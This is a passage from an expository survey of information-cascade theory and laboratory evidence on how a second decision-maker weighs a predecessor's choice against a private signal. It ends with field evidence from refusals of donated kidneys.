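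The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues also explains why so little information gets through when signals are bounded. Its "Two-Signal Principle" holds that, from even starting odds, the public belief never reflects more evidence than two of the strongest possible signals would provide. Once the public evidence outweighs the strongest signal a person could have, she follows it whatever she knows, so her choice adds no information. The belief can therefore pass the strength of one such signal only in a single step, when someone adds her own signal to a belief still below that level. With equally precise plots, that person is often Bob, when he agrees with Ann.

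### A wrong herd that ends too late

Even when signals are unbounded, a line of farmers can take a long time to correct itself. With the unbounded plots, if H is better, there is a 64 per cent chance that every farmer from Ann onwards sows H. If L is better, the probability that the first n farmers all sow H is about 1/(πn), which is 3 per cent for ten farmers and 0.3 per cent for a hundred. This wrong run is certain to end, but its expected length is infinite, because the probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum over an endless line is infinite. The sum grows slowly, to about 4.5 wrong choices among the first million farmers.

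In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain call learning efficient only if the expected number of wrong choices is finite. Whether learning is efficient depends on how common very strong signals are. Suppose the chance of a signal that would by itself put someone's belief in H below q shrinks in proportion to q^α as q gets small. Learning is then efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. For the unbounded plots, α is exactly 1, the smallest value at which learning is inefficient.

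Brandl and his co-authors asked whether a planner who decides what each person learns about earlier choices could make the expected number of mistakes finite. They proved that for signals of this type he can't. If he tells people a lot, they rely on it and their choices reveal little, but if he tells them little, they make more mistakes. So hiding earlier choices from guinea pigs can make people further along the line right more often, but it can't by itself make the expected number of mistakes finite.

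A planner can help the group learn by paying people to go against the herd. He must be ready to offer substantial sums to an endless number of people, so no fixed budget is enough. But hardly anyone takes the money, and he can keep his expected spending as low as he likes.

### When a true cascade starts

Herrera and Hörner's condition, which requires a rising hazard ratio and its counterpart in the other direction, separates limit cascades from true ones. If it holds and Ann's choice depended on her signal, then the choice of everyone after her also depends on their own signal. For Bob, this guarantee is stronger than the earlier proof's because it doesn't require even starting odds or symmetric signals. The bounded plots meet the condition, so their line never reaches a true cascade.

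Signals with a limited number of possible values never meet this condition. If plots gave yields only in whole sacks, and no yield were conclusive, a true cascade would eventually start.

The difference between a limit cascade and a true one can matter a great deal for Bob, as another of Herrera and Hörner's examples shows. Suppose every reading from 0 to 1 is equally common if H is better, and the density is 3/2 × (1 − s²) if L is better. High readings can be almost conclusive evidence for H, but the strongest evidence for L has a ratio of only 2/3. From even odds, Ann sows H if her reading is above 0.58, and the odds rise to 1.84. The worst reading Bob could get lowers them to 1.22, so he copies her. If she sows L, the odds fall to 0.75, and he sows H if his reading is above 0.71. When the hazard ratio falls over the whole range, as it does here, a single H starts a cascade from any starting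 belief. So if signals vary smoothly, a cascade can start with the second person or never quite start, depending on how the signals are distributed.

### Farmers who want different things

Smith and Sørensen found another way for a line of people to stop learning, which they called "confounded learning". It arises when people in the line have different preferences and onlookers can't tell who wants what.

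Suppose farmers have the unbounded plots and half of them have marshy land, where the merits of the seeds are reversed. On the marsh, failing to sow H when it is the better seed costs four times as much as sowing it when it is the worse one, so these farmers sow H unless the odds of state H are above 4 to 1. The public belief in state H is now 2/3. A farmer on ordinary land sows H if her reading is above 1/3, which happens with probability 8/9 in state H and 4/9 in state L. A farmer on marshy land sows H if her reading is below 2/3, which happens with probability 4/9 in state H and 8/9 in state L.

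In either state, then, two farmers in three sow H. An onlooker who can't see what land a farmer has learns nothing from her field, although she chose according to her plot. If Ann's choice brought the public belief to 2/3, Carol would learn nothing from Bob's choice, even though he hadn't copied Ann. This would be a coincidence in Bob's case, but in a long line of farmers the public belief can settle at such a point.

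### Three or more states

With two states, the starting odds can decide whether Bob copies Ann. But as long as they rule out neither state, they don't affect whether a long line of people can herd on the wrong choice. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, shows that this is no longer true with three states.

In one of Chen's examples, investors decide whether to buy an asset that may be undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Buying gains 1 if the asset is undervalued, because the price will recover, or if it is overvalued, because the investor can profit from the bubble. Buying loses 1 if the asset is fairly valued, and not buying gains or loses nothing. Each investor's signal is the number of the state plus normally distributed noise.

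A very low signal makes an investor almost certain that the asset is undervalued, and a very high signal makes her almost certain that it is overvalued. No single signal can make her almost certain that it is fairly valued, because signals near 2 are also quite common in the other two states. If she starts out thinking the three states are equally likely, she never thinks fair value is more than 45 per cent likely, so she buys whatever signal she sees.

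Suppose the starting belief in fair value is 38 per cent, with 31 per cent for each of the other two states. Ann stays out if her signal is within about a seventh of a point of 2, and otherwise buys. If she buys, the belief in fair value drops only to 37 per cent, but no signal could then raise Bob's belief in it above 49 per cent, so he copies her whatever his signal. With two states and unbounded signals, he could always have received a signal strong enough to outweigh her choice. Here he copies her even though signals can distinguish any two of the states as sharply as one likes.

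Adding an option can solve the problem, as it sometimes did for the farmers. If investors can also sell a small amount, which pays only if the asset is overvalued, Bob will sell after a high enough signal, so his choice depends on what he knows. Chen shows that a long line of investors then learns the right choice from every starting belief. If the noise instead follows the lopsided Gumbel distribution, investors can wrongly herd on buying from every starting belief that rules out no state, even when they can sell. The difference is whether signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against each option, a condition Chen calls "escapability". Whether it holds depends on the payoffs as well as the signals, because the payoffs determine which states count against an option. If it fails, a wrong herd is possible from at least some starting belief.

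In another of Chen's examples, whether anyone ever chooses L depends on the starting belief. Option H is again right in states 1 and 3 and wrong in state 2. A signal can nearly rule out state 1 or state 3, but never both. If states 1 and 3 both start out at least as likely as state 2, nobody will ever choose L, because nearly ruling out one of them still leaves the other.

If states 1 and 3 begin equally likely, and each less likely than state 2, every choice of H raises the probability of both by the same amount relative to state 2. As the run of H's continues, the belief approaches one third for each state, and the line can keep choosing H even if state 2 is the true one. If state 1 begins slightly more likely than state 3, a long run of H's makes onlookers certain of state 1. The line then learns the right option from almost every starting belief outside the region where nobody ever chooses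 L.

This result is delicate, because a slight change to the signals in one direction makes wrong herds possible from every starting belief that rules out no state, though the same change in the other direction leaves the result intact. Chen also identifies a large class of cases in which the starting belief doesn't matter. The states must have a natural order, with higher signals pointing to higher states, and each option must be the single best choice over an unbroken range of states. If the only choices are to buy or stay out, buying fails this test because it is right at both ends of the scale and wrong in the middle.

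## What second movers do in experiments

Experimenters can study how real people in Bob's position choose by giving people signals, recording them and comparing them with the choices that follow. Most such experiments use long lines of people, but several still show what the second person does when their signal contradicts the first choice.

### Balls and urns

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test of the 1992 theory in 1997. Two urns were equally likely to be in use. Urn A held two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held two b's and one a. Six subjects took turns seeing one ball in private and guessing the urn aloud. The starting odds and the signal precision of 2/3 were therefore the same as for the farmers.

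Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2004), in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, re-examined 45 of these sequences. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64 per cent of them, and formed and broke in 27 per cent. People in a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and about 5 per cent of the time when their ball agreed with it.

The second guess is the hardest to grade, because a subject who heard "A" and then drew a b had exactly equal evidence for A and B. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether cascades come from Bayesian reasoning. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their subjects' choices much better than Bayesian reasoning did.

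Goeree and his co-authors then ran longer lines at Caltech and UCLA, with 20 or 40 people choosing in turn. Signals came from urns of nine balls and had a precision of 5/9 or 6/9. Across 322 sequences, 85 per cent of people at a tie followed their own signal. That figure covers second movers and also later people whose predecessors' choices had cancelled out. If it holds for Bob at a precision of 2/3, his agreement with Ann has a ratio of 1.65, and two H fields should make Carol 77 per cent confident in H. That is closer to the 80 per cent she would reach if he always followed his own plot than to the 71 per cent she would reach if he flipped a coin at ties.

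Part of the reason may be that people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the first person guesses against her own ball 5 per cent of the time. Her "A" then has a ratio of 1.86 instead of 2, and a second person who draws b is 48 per cent confident in A. "B" is now the better guess instead of a tie, but only slightly. Subjects earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one, so "B" was worth about three cents more on average.

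Three cents seems too little to move 85 per cent of people. Goeree and colleagues fitted a model in which people make random errors, but make costly ones less often. The model fit much better once it allowed people to misjudge their own signal. The best estimate was that people count one signal as 2.46 signals, which means they treat a ball that is right two times in three as if it were right 85 per cent of the time.

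### Recording the cutoff instead of the choice

Because agreement can result from copying, Çelen and Kariv asked subjects how they would decide before showing them their signals. Each subject's signal was a number drawn at random from −10 to 10, with all values equally likely. Option A paid if the sum of everyone's numbers was positive, and option B paid if it was negative. Each subject saw the earlier choices and named a cutoff before seeing her own number. The computer then drew her number and chose A for her if it was above the cutoff and B if it was below.

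The cutoff shows which numbers would have changed a person's choice. The first person should set hers at 0. If she chooses A, her number was between 0 and 10, or 5 on average, so the second person should choose A unless his number is below −5. A cutoff of −10 would mean that he copies her whatever his number is, and a cutoff of 0 would mean that he ignores her choice. A third person who has seen two A's should set her cutoff at −7.5.

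The second subjects set their cutoffs much too close to 0. Çelen and Kariv wrote, in a passage quoted in a later experimental paper, that "subjects tend to undervalue sharply the first subjects' decisions". An onlooker who assumed the correct cutoff of −5 would therefore infer too little from the second person's agreement. If the actual cutoff were −2, for example, a second A would mean an average number of 4, but the onlooker would estimate 2.5.

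A second person who keeps his cutoff close to 0 may think too highly of his own number or too little of the first person's judgement. The cutoff alone does not show which, so an experiment needs two measurements from the same person to tell.

### Two predictions from the same second mover

De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) took these two measurements at University College London in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*. Their subjects, mostly undergraduates, predicted whether a good was worth 0 or 100, with both values equally likely. A coloured ball gave each subject a signal with a precision of 0.7, or between 0.70 and 0.71 in some sessions. The first subject saw a ball and stated the percentage chance that the good was worth 100. The second subject saw that number and made their own prediction, then saw a ball and made a second prediction. The experiment used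 the seed merchant's payment rule, which rewards people for stating what they believe.

The main treatment had 119 subjects in lines of up to ten, each line playing 15 or 30 rounds. The analysis uses only the first two positions. For each prediction, the economists calculated the weight the subject must have given to the new information. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, and a weight of 2 means the prediction moved as far as two signals should have moved it. For comparison, 36 other subjects each saw both balls themselves, one after the other.

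| Who predicts, and after what | Median weight |
|---|---|
| First subject, after their own ball | 1.00 |
| Second subject, after the first subject's number | 0.94 |
| Second subject, after a ball that confirms their first prediction | 0.96 |
| Second subject, after a ball that contradicts it | 1.70 |
| One person alone, after a second ball that confirms the first | 1.30 |
| One person alone, after a second ball that contradicts the first | 1.00 |

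The fourth row is the main result. Suppose a second subject sees a prediction of 70 and also predicts 70. If she then sees a contradicting ball, she should move to exactly 50, because the two signals cancel. With a weight of 1.70 on her ball, she moves to 36. More than 70 per cent of the predictions made after a contradicting ball fell on the ball's side of 50, so most of these subjects would have gone against their predecessor if forced to choose between two options.

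Earlier experiments couldn't have found this difference between confirming and contradicting signals. When someone makes one choice between two options and her signal agrees with her predecessor's choice, she chooses the same option whatever weight she gives the signal. Only the choices of people with contradicting signals revealed anything about how they weighted them, so overweighting one's own signal looked like a general habit.

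First subjects moved to the wrong side of 50 only 3.5 per cent of the time, so any number above 50 was almost as good as seeing a green ball, and the second subject's first prediction should have been 69 in every such case. Instead, second subjects gave more weight to higher numbers. The median weight was 0.48 for numbers up to 66.7, 0.89 for numbers up to 83.4 and 1.31 above that. The subjects who had trusted the first subject most were the ones who later overweighted their own ball. The median weight on a contradicting ball was 0.96 among subjects whose own first prediction was no more than 66.7, and 3.34 among those who had gone above 83.4.

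Careless answers probably do not explain this asymmetry. Someone who believes 70 but types 90 will seem to overreact when a contradicting ball brings her back to 50. But people working alone would make the same slips, and they gave a contradicting ball a median weight of exactly 1, though that group is small and its answers vary a lot. Dropping all second predictions of exactly 50 also makes the asymmetry stronger.

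### Why contradiction lowers trust too far

A correct reasoner trusts a predecessor slightly less after seeing evidence against her, but doesn't count that evidence twice. Suppose Bob is 90 per cent sure that Ann read her ball correctly, and thinks that otherwise she read it backwards. After she backs a value of 100, he is 66 per cent confident in 100. If he then draws a ball that contradicts her choice, his confidence falls to 45 per cent. The ball also lowers his trust in Ann from 90 per cent to 87, but the 45 per cent already includes that change. If he first lowered his trust to 87 per cent and then worked out his confidence in 100 from the beginning, he would count the same ball twice.

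Even that mistake would only take him to 44 per cent, so the subjects must have lost far more trust than Bayes' rule allows. De Filippis and colleagues tested this with 56 new subjects. The second person stated the chance that the first had seen a green ball, again before and after seeing a ball of their own. Someone who starts at 90 per cent should fall to 87 after a contradicting ball, but the most common answer was 50. The median weight was 2.63 for contradicting balls and 1.01 for confirming ones.

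De Filippis and colleagues explain this with a model they call Likelihood Ratio Test Updating, in which a second subject has a range of possible beliefs about how often predecessors answer at random. If what she has seen looks sufficiently more likely to have come from a sensible predecessor than from a random one, she adopts the most trusting belief in the range. Otherwise she adopts the least trusting. She then applies Bayes' rule. A ball that contradicts her predecessor makes the predecessor look less likely to be sensible, so it can switch her from the most trusting belief to the least trusting, and she recalculates everything using the new belief.

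In the extreme case, the range runs from complete trust to none. If her predecessor says 70 and her own ball confirms it, the subject still trusts her predecessor and says 84. If her ball contradicts it, she goes by her ball alone and says 30. The range that best fits the data is narrower, from 0 to 30 per cent of people answering at random. On these estimates, second subjects fully trust a number above 83.4 when they first see it, but stop trusting it in 69 per cent of cases once their own ball contradicts it.

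One rival to the new model is ordinary Bayesian updating with a single fixed belief about predecessors. The new model includes this rival as a special case, so it was bound to fit at least as well. To allow for this, De Filippis and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the single-belief model and refitted both models to each. The new model's advantage in fit was as large as on the real data in only 0.8 per cent of them.

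In the other rival explanation, the person also starts from a range of beliefs, but she updates all of them instead of choosing one, then decides according to how cautious she is. De Filippis and colleagues call this Full Bayesian Updating in a 2020 version of their study, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2022. After a 70 and a contradicting ball, the extreme range leaves her with beliefs from 30 (a worthless predecessor) to 50 (a reliable one). If she guards against the worst case, she says 50, where she can't lose much. Most of the subjects said less than 50. In the 2018 tests, neither this rival nor a less cautious variant did better than a single fixed belief.

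The evidence against both rivals is stronger than the evidence for this exact model. For instance, the model predicts that a confirming ball will often restore trust in middling numbers, and the raw data show no sign of that. Other ways of switching between views of a predecessor might fit the data as well. But the asymmetry itself appeared again in further sessions in which precision varied from person to person between 0.5 and 1.

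### Trusting oneself or distrusting others

Overconfidence could mean that Bob overrates his own signal or that he underrates Ann's. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, separate these possibilities by using the same procedure with every subject in the line. Each subject predicts once after seeing the earlier numbers and again after seeing a ball. They use the two predictions to estimate how much weight subjects give to each predecessor's signal and to their own.

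Subjects gave their own signal a weight close to 1 and every predecessor's signal a constant weight below 1. They were overconfident only in that they distrusted others. When one person saw all the balls directly, all the weights were close to 1, so the distrust came from having to rely on other people's judgement.

A weight near 1 on one's own signal is probably consistent with the 1.70 in the other study. The median weight in the study by De Filippis and colleagues was 1.16 over confirming and contradicting balls together, and a single average does not show the difference between the two cases. The contradicting case is the one that matters for a second mover, because only then is his choice between two options in doubt.

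The same estimates count against the mistake Eyster and Rabin describe, in which people treat each earlier choice as an independent signal. Angrisani's subjects counted each earlier signal less than once, and early signals no more heavily than later ones. But according to Angrisani and colleagues, Kübler and Weizsäcker found in 2004 that people tend to count how many predecessors chose each option, giving each choice too little weight and forgetting that those predecessors influenced one another. Eyster and co-authors found little distrust of predecessors in a 2015 experiment where subjects only had to add up numbers. People may trust a predecessor more when the task is too easy to get wrong.

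Second movers might also reveal their signals on purpose, to help whoever comes next. In nine sessions, economists tested this with two lines of people guessing side by side. Everyone who guessed later could see the guesses of the seven people in one line, but nobody could see those of the eight in the other. Each person had one signal with a precision of 2/3. People whose guesses were visible contradicted their own signals less often than those whose guesses were private, so some of the excess reliance on private signals looks like consideration for others. But that can't explain all of it, because De Filippis and colleagues found the asymmetry even in sessions with only two people in a line, where the second had nobody to help.

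### How much evidence it takes

Most studies have too few second movers to show how convincing an earlier choice must be before people abandon their own signal. To find out, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments on the 1992 model. The same combination of earlier choices and private signal comes up many times in the pooled data, so he could estimate how often going against the signal would have been right in each situation and compare this with how often people did it.

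If people judged the odds correctly, most would go against their signal once it was more likely to be wrong than right. Weizsäcker found that the average person does so only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, people earned only 53 per cent of what they could have, little more than by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, criticised Weizsäcker's estimates of what an action is worth. That value depends on how other people choose, which has to be estimated from the data, and on how good the signals are, which the experimenter fixes in advance. Weizsäcker's method in effect estimated both. If a situation comes up 25 times, the estimated chance that a signal is right will typically be off by about ten percentage points, even if everyone knows that the urn holds two a's and one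 b. Recalculating the payoffs with the true signal qualities changed the measure of how well people learn from others, but confirmed that people's expectations are mistaken.

Rules of this kind are more accurate for people who have seen one or two choices than for people who have seen many. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* reports the opposite error, too much copying, among subjects who see a handful of others make the same choice and whose own choices nobody will see.

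### What Carol should make of it

The 2-to-1 rule matters for Bob because most of his reasons to copy Ann are weaker than 2 to 1. The table applies the rule to pairs of farmers who start from even odds. The last two columns give Carol's confidence in H after both farmers have sown it.

| Ann's precision | Bob's precision | Odds on Ann's seed when Bob's plot contradicts her | Carol, if Bob follows the better odds | Carol, if Bob needs 2 to 1 |
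|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 70% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.71 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.67 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.86 | 90% | 90% |

In the first two rows, Bob should copy but goes by his own plot. He is therefore right 60 per cent of the time instead of 70 in the first row, and 70 instead of 80 in the second, but Carol learns his result. Banerjee's diners would also do better as a group. The second person's signal for B leaves the odds of A at only 1.04 to 1, far short of 2 to 1, so she would go to B. The third person would then have good reason to follow her own signal for B, and the crowd would end up in the better restaurant.

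Carol benefits only if she knows that Bob behaves like this. If she assumes that he follows the better odds, she will take his agreement for copying and stay at 70 per cent in the first row instead of reaching 78. The experiments suggest that people in her position make roughly this mistake. According to Angrisani and colleagues' summary, Çelen and Kariv's early choosers relied heavily on their own signals, which made their choices informative, but later choosers did not take this into account. Distrust of earlier choices leads Bob to follow his own signal, and it also leads Carol to discount what his choice reveals.

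When signals differ in strength, a second mover who overweights his own signal reveals less about it by going against the first choice and more by agreeing with it. Angrisani and colleagues report that in Nöth and Weber's 2003 experiment, which used strong and weak signals, second subjects with a weak signal tended to follow it against the first choice, although they should have followed the first choice. Suppose half of all plots have precision 0.8 and half 0.6, and each farmer knows only her own. To Bob, Ann's H is then as informative as a signal with the average precision, 0.7. If he reasons correctly, he sows L against it only when he gets l on a plot with precision 0.8. If he always trusts his own signal, he sows L after any l, so his L no longer shows that his signal was strong, but his H shows that it was h.

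| After Ann sows H | Carol's belief in H, if Bob reasons correctly | Carol's belief in H, if Bob goes by his own plot |
|---|---|---|
| Bob also sows H | 78% | 84% |
| Bob sows L | 37% | 50% |

Overweighting private information therefore makes agreement more informative and disagreement less so. The overturning principle, that a single contrary choice should outweigh the choices before it, requires that people go against their predecessors only for good reason. Real second movers also do so when their private information is too weak to justify it.

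When people state their beliefs, Carol can go wrong by using Bob's number and ignoring Ann's, even though his already includes hers. If Ann says 70 and Bob, having seen a contradicting ball, says 36, he has given her signal too little weight. If Carol adopts his number, she will favour L when the two signals in fact cancel. She does better to look at which way Bob moved from Ann's number. He moved down, so he saw an l, and if she knows that all signals have precision 0.7, her belief should be 50 per cent.

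### Long lines that correct themselves

Second movers' choices affect what happens later in the line, as the long sequences run by Goeree and colleagues show. According to the standard theory, once one option is ahead by two choices, everyone after that should choose it. In the experiment, only 25 of the 322 sequences had a cascade that formed and then held to the end. None of the 56 sequences with 40 people and signals of precision 5/9 did, and these averaged between seven and eight separate cascades, each about two choices long.

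People who broke a cascade were usually following their own signal, as Bob does at a tie. In 84 per cent of the breaks, the person's own signal contradicted the cascade. A break is therefore evidence of that person's signal, and the next person could sensibly treat the question as open again. More than three-quarters of the choices made straight after a break matched the chooser's own signal.

Breaks in a cascade carry information, so they correct errors more often than they create them. After a break, an incorrect cascade was followed by a correct one in more than 21 per cent of cases, while a correct cascade was followed by an incorrect one in under 6 per cent. In the model fitted by Goeree and colleagues, people sometimes err and everyone allows for this, so every choice reveals a little private information and the public belief eventually reaches the truth. Individuals keep making mistakes,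 so their choices end up less accurate than the public belief.

People lean towards their own signals in every version of the model, but the estimated size of the lean varies. The subjects in Goeree's sequences never stated their beliefs, so the overweighting of 2.46 comes from fitting a formula to their guesses. A version in which some people guess at random, and others know that they do, fits nearly as well, and combining it with overweighting lowers the estimate to 1.81.

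### Why field data rarely settle the matter

Outside the laboratory, nobody records the signals, so a list of choices can rule out very little. Goeree and colleagues give the example of four people with equally precise signals who choose A, A, A and then B. The first must have seen an a. The second and third may have followed her whatever they saw, because the evidence each had was either tied or favored A. If they did, the evidence was also tied for the fourth, who saw a b and chose B. The same argument works for any sequence, so a researcher who sees only the choices can always find signals that make them reasonable.

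A more practical difficulty is that people who choose alike often know the same things. Juanjuan Zhang's *The Sound of Silence* (2010) deals with this problem in a setting where copying would be harmful. American hospitals offer a donated kidney to patients on a waiting list one at a time, in order. A patient who receives an offer can infer that everyone ahead of her refused. If she takes their refusals as evidence that the kidney is poor, she may refuse it too, and the next patient will see one more refusal.

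The refusal rate can rise along the list, as it might with copying, even if patients ignore each other. Suppose half of the kidneys look good, and doctors can see which ones from the donor's records but the researcher can't. Patients refuse 30 per cent of the good-looking kidneys and 90 per cent of the others. The first patient refuses 60 per cent of the kidneys she is offered. Only refused kidneys reach the second patient, and these are mostly the poor-looking ones, so she refuses 75 per cent. The third refuses 84 per cent.

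Zhang therefore modelled each patient's decision individually, with the medical facts, the patient's private judgement and the inference from earlier refusals as separate influences. She found strong evidence that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of a worse kidney, which made them more inclined to refuse and left usable kidneys unused despite the shortage. In her simulations, patients would have used kidneys more efficiently if they had known the reasons for earlier refusals. For example, if someone turned a kidney down because it suited her body badly, her refusal gives the next patient no reason to avoid it.

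Zhang's kidney study is about as good as field evidence on this question gets, but it still relies on a model to infer what each patient privately thought. An experimenter can count how many second movers with a contrary signal followed the first, whereas Zhang could only test which pattern of unseen judgements, with or without learning from others, best explained the refusals. Her result shows that refusals affect later patients on average, but not whether any particular patient who refused second would have refused anyway.
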